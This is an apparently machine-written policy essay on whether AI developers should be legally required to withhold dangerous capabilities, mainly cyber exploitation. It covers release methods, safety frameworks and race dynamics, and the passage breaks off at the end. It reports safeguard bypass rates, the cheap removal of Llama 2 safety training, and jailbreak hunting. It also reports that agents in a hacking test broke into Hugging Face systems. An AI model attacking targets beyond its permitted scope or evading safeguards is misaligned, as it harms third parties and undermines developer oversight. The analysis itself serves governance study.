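# Should the law require AI developers to withhold dangerous capabilities?

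## What does it mean to withhold a dangerous capability, and who decides?

AI developers sometimes build models with abilities they would rather not give everyone. A model that writes good software can also find flaws in other people's software and write programs that exploit them. The developer may keep such a model to itself, give it to a few chosen users, or release it with some uses blocked. Developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to do any of this, but lawmakers have proposed making it a legal duty.

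A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with more than 100 expert contributors, uses "frontier" in nearly the same sense. Under this definition, the capability needed to qualify rises as the field advances, which suits researchers but is awkward for a statute. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) therefore uses a fixed threshold, defining a frontier model as one whose training, including later rounds, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

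A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm if someone misused it or if nobody controlled it. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, gives a typical list from an early draft of the California bill. The list covered expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; carrying out or assisting a cyberattack; committing serious crimes such as theft or extortion with little human involvement; and escaping the control of the developer or user.

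"Capability" here means what a model can be made to do, which may be more than it does in ordinary use. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, but this usually leaves the underlying skill in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

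Refusals of this kind are one type of safeguard, a measure to block harmful use of a model. Developers also use filters, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and account checks, which let them find and ban people who repeatedly make harmful requests. They combine several safeguards because each one sometimes fails.

### One skill for attack and defence

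Nearly all software contains vulnerabilities, flaws that an outsider could use to crash it, read its data or take it over. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day if the software's maker does not yet know about it and so has had zero days to fix it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes two abilities that an attacker needs: finding a vulnerability in the code, and developing an exploit, the exact input that uses the vulnerability to cause a crash or a break-in.

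Defenders need to find vulnerabilities before they can repair them, and they also have a use for exploits. Tools that scan code report some flaws that are not there, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic opened only to selected organisations in April 2026, raised few false alarms. A request to find a flaw and demonstrate it can therefore read the same whether it comes from the program's maintainer or from a thief.

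Anthropic also did not set out to teach the model this skill. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that it emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for legal rules, had already listed among its central problems that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and undetected.

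Carlini and colleagues compare such models to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard defensive tool. The comparison favours wide release in the long run, but it deserves some caution because it comes from a company that sells such models. The researchers concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release models carelessly, which is why they favour giving defenders access first. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions could instead slow the spread of defensive tools and leave a country less secure. Much of the dispute about cyber capability is therefore about who gets access first and how long they have it before others do.

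### Ways of withholding

Withholding can be nearly total or quite slight. A developer can almost always relax its restrictions later, but tightening them again is harder, and how hard depends on what outsiders already have.

The most complete method is to leave the dangerous material out of training, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues screened training text for keywords that suggested knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and in one version a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents. They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (small by current standards) on what remained. The strictest version dropped 8 to 9 percent of documents. The filtered models did badly on questions used as a proxy for weapons knowledge and showed no loss in other areas. They also resisted the researchers' attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, through as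 many as 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), over ten times what defences added after training had withstood. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also, at intervals during training, pushed the model away from predicting medical writing. An attacker then needed over twenty times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone to match an unfiltered model.

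These results are good, but they cover a narrow case. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it along with the question, for example through a search tool, and none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined this with fine-tuning. Both experiments also dealt with bodies of knowledge. Cyber skill seems harder to remove because, according to Carlini and colleagues, it comes from being good at code in general. Bengio and colleagues likewise judge that filtering works better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A developer that changes its mind can teach the model the omitted material through more training.

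The next option is to keep the finished model internal. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access from fully closed to fully open, and this is the closed end. It is the easiest choice to reverse, since the developer can release the model at any time. But it withholds the capability incompletely, because the capability exists, the developer's own staff may be using it, and a thief who copied the model would have all of it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

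Vetted access gives a model, or its more sensitive functions, only to approved users such as security teams. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a scheme in which defenders who pass the company's checks get fewer refusals on authorised security work, while requests that could enable real-world harm stay restricted. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) presents this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities, with plans to admit thousands of individuals. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* mentions a similar planned verification programme that would open its restricted models to many more organisations for specific defensive tasks. At that scale, protection depends on the quality of the checks, because cancelling an account does not take back an exploit the user has already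 built.

Release with safeguards opens the model to the public but blocks some requests. Developers may treat vetted access as a step toward this kind of release. Willison, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, quotes the company's statement that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped eventually to let users deploy models of that class "at scale", once it had safeguards able to catch the most dangerous outputs. Because the model runs on computers the developer controls, it can tighten a filter for every user at once or switch the model off. But safeguards can be bypassed. Bengio (2025) reported in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past them about half the time. At that rate, safeguards withhold a capability from casual users far more than from skilled and patient ones.

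Staged release is the mildest form of withholding, since it is temporary. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes releasing a hosted model to a small, selected group and then to wider ones, so that faults surface while few people depend on it and the developer can update or withdraw it with little disruption. Unlike approval of a security team, which may be a permanent condition of use, each stage is meant to end. Some developers use the early stages to prepare for publishing the model itself, which is different from widening access to a hosted one.

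A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. This greatly benefits researchers and users with little money, but the developer gives up control. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit usage, revoke access, repair safeguards and retire the model. It can do none of this to a downloaded copy, and it cannot recall the weights even if a later law or court order requires it. Hosting sites can take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual wrongdoers, but a motivated person can find a copy that someone else has kept. Trained refusals do not last long either. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the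 safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Only capabilities the model never learned stay missing, and someone can still add those with further training.

### The ladder of obligation

Any of these methods may be backed only by a company's promise, or by a law that forbids release without permission. Most of the leading developers have made their promises in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which precautions. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A legislature can leave these commitments voluntary or add legal requirements step by step.

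| Obligation | What the developer must do | May it release a model that it judges dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Private promise | Nothing in law; it keeps to its own policy if it chooses | Yes |
| Duty to publish a policy | Tell the public how it assesses and handles dangerous capabilities | Yes, once it has published |
| Duty to follow the policy | Act as its own policy provides | Yes, if the policy allows it or the developer first changes the policy |
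| Duty to meet a government standard | Take the precautions that the government has set | Only if the model meets the standard |
| Release veto | Hold or withdraw the model if an authority objects | Yes, unless the authority steps in |
| Licensing | Obtain an authority's approval before release | Not until the authority approves |

The developer writes the rules under each duty up to and including a duty to follow its own policy, and somebody else writes them from a government standard onward. A release veto and a licence both allow an authority to keep a model from the public, but if the authority does nothing, a model subject to a veto is released, while one that needs a licence has to wait. A short-staffed agency would therefore make a veto weak and a licence slow. Laws can also combine these duties, for instance by attaching a veto to a standard.

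The most important distinction among forms of restraint is whether they are voluntary or mandatory. Restraint is voluntary if the developer chooses it and may end it without breaking any law. It is mandatory if a law or binding order requires it and is enforced by a penalty or a court. A statute that requires only disclosure leaves restraint voluntary, even if every clause is compulsory.

California legislators have drafted both a ban on dangerous releases and a requirement only to explain them. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The July 2025 draft of its successor, SB 53, would have required a developer whose release posed a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons for going ahead, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A company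 could have acknowledged that its model was dangerous, released it anyway, and still complied with this provision. The enacted version requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but they set the thresholds themselves and may change the framework if they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The committee told members in September 2025 that the final bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

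Compulsory disclosure still has some value. Outsiders can compare what a company does with what it said it would do, and a company that must publish its policy has a reason to write a decent one. But a developer under such a law can drop a precaution by amending its policy. California's legislators acknowledged this limit in the findings of SB 53, writing that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

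Today the developer usually decides. Its staff choose the thresholds, run or commission the tests, interpret the results and choose the form of release, and outsiders mostly learn of the decision afterwards. Toh and Jain say this arrangement is fast but lacks independent verification. They consider thresholds set in statute authoritative but slow and coarse, and would prefer an independent body to certify who may use which systems. *After Mythos*, from the advocacy group ARI, praised Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview as "responsible, yet ultimately voluntary", and warned that little would reliably compel the next developer to do the same.

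## What have AI companies withheld by choice, and how firm were their promises?

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of voluntary restraint, because Anthropic published the test results behind its decision. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, reported that the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

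Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical document published the same day, compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model until then. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known vulnerabilities to be found again from rough descriptions, Mythos Preview succeeded on its first try 83 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for Opus 4.6. The gap in writing exploits was wider. In earlier work on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned that task into a test of 250 trials. Mythos Preview reliably picked out the most useful bugs and exploited four of them, while Opus 4.6 exploited one, unreliably. Anthropic ran the test without the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page's code, so Mythos Preview was not breaking into Firefox as people use it.

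Outside testers also saw a large jump in capability, but they found some limits. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. The networks it broke into had weak security and nobody defending them. It failed on a simulation of industrial control equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, fully patched sandbox. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, describes a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which the model completed an average of 22 of 32 attack steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. CMS mentions the suspicion that warnings like Anthropic's are publicity, but the institute's result makes the capability itself hard to dismiss that way, even if the announcement helped sales.

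Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview because attackers could use these skills too. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, its own safety framework, Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It could have released the model without breaking any promise. This reflects well on the people who decided, but it also means that the most prominent act of withholding to date was a discretionary judgement that no published rule would oblige Anthropic to repeat.

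Anthropic also kept using the model internally. It gave staff an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, after its own 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems.

### From a closed list to the public

Anthropic chose which other organisations could use Mythos Preview. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Google, a direct competitor in frontier models. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Its terms limited partners to security work. Monitoring programs flagged suspect requests, such as writing a computer worm, but Anthropic did not block them.

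By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organisations under entry requirements that it set. A private company was therefore deciding whose software would be checked first, though Anthropic had suggested in its original announcement that an independent body of firms and governments might be better placed to run such work in the medium term.

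On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its filters, called classifiers, detect requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a rival. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Vetted users get Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Both versions have stayed on sale since, apart from an interruption that followed a US government order in June 2026.

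Rerouting is a clever compromise because a programmer whose harmless question trips the filter still gets a decent answer. That lets the company set the filter broadly, which Anthropic admitted doing in order to release the model sooner. The protection is only as good as the classifiers, though. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos had needed 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel. Outsiders paid by Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across the board, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic concedes that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough for it to notice.

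Anthropic's release of Fable 5 was consistent with its April plan to offer models of this class once it had suitable safeguards. But Anthropic had set no test for the safeguards and no earliest release date, so it decided for itself when the condition was met.

### Vetting users at OpenAI

OpenAI offered broader access from the start. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a vetting programme in February, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and two months before Mythos Preview. In April, OpenAI added tiers, the highest of which gave access to a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations that then had access to Mythos Preview.

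OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what each level of access allows. In one example, the company asked for an exploit of a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered defensive help. The same model wrote the exploit for a verified defender, but would not try it on a live machine. GPT-5.5-Cyber, available only in a limited preview, wrote the exploit and tried it on a live machine. OpenAI trained this last version mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than the standard one, so the three levels differ mainly in what the model refuses to do rather than in its skill.

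In August OpenAI extended Daybreak, its programme for defenders, to two tiers called Blue and Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) links the change to the high refusal rates many defenders were meeting across all the leading models. The Red tier came with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which can find zero-days and build chains of exploits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. In October Anthropic replaced its hand-picked partnership with three tiers for which security teams can apply. Within eight months of the first scheme, both companies had graded access for security professionals and a filtered model for the public.

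### Removing a skill and delaying a model

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, could not use filters or vetting in the same way, because it publishes its models' weights. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the model scored 81 percent on one hacking test, instead of the 90.5 percent it would otherwise have reached. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent.

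Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. That is a real sacrifice for a company competing on benchmarks, and it is the only kind of restraint here that remains in a downloaded copy. The public model was still far better at hacking than the one before. This is what one would expect if cyber skill comes mostly from general coding ability, as Carlini and colleagues reported of Mythos Preview.

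Anthropic went further in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Amodei said that no incident had prompted these measures.

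The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. That figure comes from a model and could be well off, but a small effect is easy to believe because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and nothing obliged its rivals to wait. One company's pause appears to do very little to slow the field, though the six weeks might still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses them to secure its systems.

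### What the frameworks promised

The companies made all of these decisions case by case. A safety framework is supposed to settle such questions before a company has a finished model to sell. Anthropic (*Responsible Scaling Policy*), OpenAI (*Preparedness Framework*) and Google DeepMind (*Frontier Safety Framework*) have all rewritten their frameworks.

| Framework | What would hold a model back |
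|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic pauses training or delays release whenever its safeguards fall behind its models' capabilities |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A model past a threshold needs a set level of safeguards before release |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic judges overall risk and publishes regular reports on it |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | No release if risk after safeguards is above "medium"; no further development if it is above "high" |
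| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a "High" model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk; development of a "Critical" one halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | If a model reaches a threshold before safeguards are ready, the company puts it on hold or takes additional precautions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A governance body within the company must accept the safety argument before general release |

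Anthropic's change was the largest. Its first policy plainly committed it to stop if safety work could not keep up. Under the versions that followed, according to the Mythos system card, the company had to decide whether each model needed a fixed set of precautions called an AI Safety Level. The version adopted in February 2026 keeps capability thresholds but relies mainly on a broad written risk assessment. TIME reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its central pledge, which was never to train a model unless it was assured in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

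OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* barred the release of any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards were applied. OpenAI could therefore release a dangerous model if the protections around it were good enough, for example if only trusted users had access. Fortune (2025) omitted this qualification when it summed up the rule as a refusal to release anything above "medium risk", and found safety experts split over the rule's removal. The revision mainly weakened the proof OpenAI needed that its safeguards were good enough. Under the 2023 text, it would run the same tests on the safeguarded model as on the bare one, trying to find the worst case, and the result had to come down to "medium". Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also removed persuasion, meaning a model's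 power to change people's beliefs, from the list of capabilities it tracks most closely, but it described the safeguards expected at each level in far more detail.

All three companies have at some point made their precautions depend on what their rivals do. A footnote in Anthropic's 2024 version allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the ground that Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, since these would protect society only if everybody used them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most careful. It says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but must first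 confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

### When a model reached the top threshold

OpenAI's rules got a serious test in August 2026. Under its framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, develop zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

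On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level in Astra, an unreleased model. It tightened security and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented this as a slowdown that the framework required.

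An incident that did not involve Astra led OpenAI to a more general pause. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also began monitoring far more of its training, which took about 20 percent as much computing as the training being monitored.

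On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The large run had restarted four days earlier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* accompanied the public launch on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with plans to add vetted defenders later.

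OpenAI arguably behaved well. It disclosed the finding the morning after reaching it, accepted delay and expense, and improved the model. In the company's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the previous model. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never went after forbidden targets, while the older model, without its production safeguards, did so 56 percent of the time.

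It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule. "Halt further development" suggests a full stop, but OpenAI made only a partial one. The company can answer that the halt lasts only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and that it specified them at once. The framework allows this reading because it lets OpenAI set the standard. OpenAI also controls the decision to release. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders may accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's conduct in August was consistent with its promise, but the promise would also have allowed many less careful choices.

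The same looseness led to an earlier dispute. ARI reports an allegation that OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity, then released it without some safeguards that critics believed the rating required. The disagreement probably comes from the framework's entry for that rating. One column requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company. The next column says the corresponding danger arises when a model combines hacking skill with an ability to act alone for long periods. A reader who applies the first column on its own will find a breach, but may find none if the second column limits when the safeguards are required.

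Both companies have also separated their own promises from their legal duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets Californian and European requirements, and kept the practices that go beyond current law in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a compliance framework, which treats an incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage as a catastrophic risk. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls voluntary, is mainly about threats to civilisation as a whole. This separation may put the more ambitious promises beyond the reach of a law such as SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

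### Scoring the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment of the companies' written commitments. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who inside the company is responsible. The researchers gave supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

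Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall comes from not adopting practices that other companies already follow. The gap between best practice and the median was widest in governance, where best practice scored 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used words like "severe" without defining them in measurable terms.

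For these figures, Stelling and colleagues checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it. Firms may do more or less than they write down. Aviation is also a demanding standard for a field this young, as the researchers acknowledge, and Anthropic's 34 percent is for a policy that it replaced two months later. More tellingly, they found that most companies attached phrases such as "may consider" to serious steps like pausing development, so an outsider could not tell in advance what the companies would do or establish afterwards whether they had done it. The researchers also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification, and that missing change logs made it hard to tell a weakening from a sensible adjustment.

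Evidence about conduct has to come from an older set of promises, eight commitments that companies made in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent. The scoring counted silence against a company, which is rather harsh on security, where a firm has good reasons to say little. Even so, the companies scored best on promises they could easily show in public that they were keeping, and worst on those where a customer would never notice whether they had.

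### Which changes can new evidence justify?

The companies can reasonably reply that they wrote their first frameworks before anybody had seen the capabilities in question, and that a policy that never changed would soon be useless. OpenAI said it revised its framework in 2025 partly because faster releases required tests it could run more often, and partly because of experience. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is now rewriting the framework again, as models approach thresholds that mostly date from 2023.

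The reply holds for many of the changes. Anthropic's tests stopped being informative once Mythos Preview solved every challenge in one standard set, so the company had to find other evidence. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, which is a sound reason to extend a framework to cover training as well as release. Changes like these reflect something developers learned about models, and they mostly add precautions.

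A change to a safety policy is harder to justify when it comes just as a rule begins to constrain the company. The Mythos system card contains an awkward example. One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns models that can "significantly help" moderately resourced, expert-backed teams to create new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, this already described Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such people more productive. It judged that the threshold was meant for much greater help, found that the model had not reached it, and said that it would probably revise the policy to match. The argument is sensible, and the experts Anthropic brought in did find the model weak at original scientific work. But the company was interpreting its own rule in its own favour after it had built the model. The same clarification would have been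 easier to trust if it had come a year earlier or from somebody else.

Other clauses concern rivals. If attackers can already get a capability from another company, withholding it does less good. That would justify relaxing a precaution against a danger that has in fact become common. It does not justify Anthropic's wider change of February 2026, which turned a promise to stop into one that applies only when the company thinks it is ahead. Anthropic now expected to lose more by keeping the old precaution while competitors carried on, but nothing learned about the models had made the precaution less necessary. A promise that lapses under competition gives the public no protection when they are most likely to need it.

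## Why might a cautious company release a dangerous model anyway?

A company that wants to avoid harm can still have more to gain from releasing a dangerous model than from withholding it. It keeps the revenue from a release, while most of the damage falls on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. If it withholds the model, it may also lose sales to a rival whose model does much the same damage.

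A small game with invented numbers shows how these pressures combine. Firms A and B each have a new model that can write working cyberattacks, and each must release it or hold it back. If both hold back, each earns $100 million from its older models. If only one releases, it earns $150 million and the other earns $40 million. If both release, they split the market and again earn $100 million each. Attackers with access to one released model do $1 billion of damage, after subtracting any benefit to defenders. A second release raises the total only to $1.2 billion, since most attackers already have what they need. Each firm bears 1 percent of the total damage, whoever caused it, for instance because customers lose trust in the whole industry.

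| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A earns $100m, B earns $100m; outsiders lose nothing | A earns $30m, B earns $140m; outsiders lose $980m |
| A releases | A earns $140m, B earns $30m; outsiders lose $980m | A earns $88m, B earns $88m; outsiders lose $1,176m |

Company A earns more by releasing its model, whether Company B holds back ($140 million against $100 million) or releases ($88 million against $30 million). B faces the same choice, so both release and earn $88 million each, although they would have earned $100 million each if both had held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

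If A held back alone, it would cost the company $58 million and prevent a sixth of the damage. A firm that counted strangers' losses as its own would still accept that cost, since holding back would spare them far more than $58 million, but its investors might not accept it.

Releasing pays if the extra revenue exceeds the firm's share of the extra damage. While B holds back, a release earns A an extra $50 million and does $1 billion of damage, so it pays if A bears less than 5 percent of the damage. Once B has released, a release earns A an extra $60 million and adds $200 million of damage, so A prefers to hold back only if it bears more than 30 percent. Both firms therefore release if their share is below 5 percent, and neither does if it is above 30 percent. In between, each does what it expects the other to do, so trust between rivals helps only in this range. At a share of 10 percent,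 for example, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 44 percent likely to do the same.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a model where two profit-maximising firms choose at every moment how fast to develop. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes more likely as the leading model gets further ahead of that research. If the risk of disaster, converted to a constant rate, is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race and cannot sustain a slowdown. If it is above (1 − g)α, mutual restraint is stable and all-out racing is not. Between the two limits, either can happen.

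In one example, the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. If its rival always races, the leader earns 0.3448 by racing too and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up. By racing, the leader gives up a period of safety for 1.5 percent more profit.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same three ranges in a game where a winner that cut corners may lose everything. If both firms must choose once between always cutting corners and never doing so, caution becomes stable only when a winner that cut corners faces a risk of ruin of about 52 percent or more. The threshold is that high because the prize is large. In the experiment, falling behind made players more likely to choose the unsafe option.

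### Races between many firms

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) extended the problem to any number of teams. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. A team that lowers its safety from 0.9 to 0.6 therefore gains 0.3 on its rivals, but its chance of causing a disaster if it wins rises from 10 to 40 percent. The model also includes "enmity", which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

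With enmity at 1 and a maximum skill of 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger here because precautions lower a team's chance of winning but benefit it only if it wins. A team with four rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less reason to be careful. The exception in the model is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams then make the race safer because the winner is more likely to be skilled enough to win without cutting corners. Lower enmity also reduces the risk. If it falls to 0.5, the risk with five teams that know nothing about their own or others' skill drops from 60 to 20 percent.

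Knowing how capable rivals are does harm because the leading team can see how close the next team is. The leader then cuts its precautions just enough that the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. At full enmity, when teams consider losing to a rival as bad as a disaster, a leader that is 0.3 ahead in capability keeps its safety level at 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster.

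Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, a firm that can hide its newest work has more to gain from breaking a slowdown, because its rival reacts late. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint may survive only if the delay between building a model and deploying it is short enough. The results differ because the firms can use information differently. Armstrong's teams run a single race, so they can use what they learn only to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a breach by speeding up, and that threat deters both from breaking the slowdown. AI companies release models every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to their situation. Openness about internal models would not start a slowdown, but it probably helps companies sustain one.

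Both models probably understate the temptation to release an AI system that is good at hacking. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the Armstrong model assumes a disaster hits every firm equally, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster destroys both competitors. But an attack on a hospital's computers would leave the developer in business, so the risk to the firm could be close to zero even when the risk to the public is large.

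### Six careful developers

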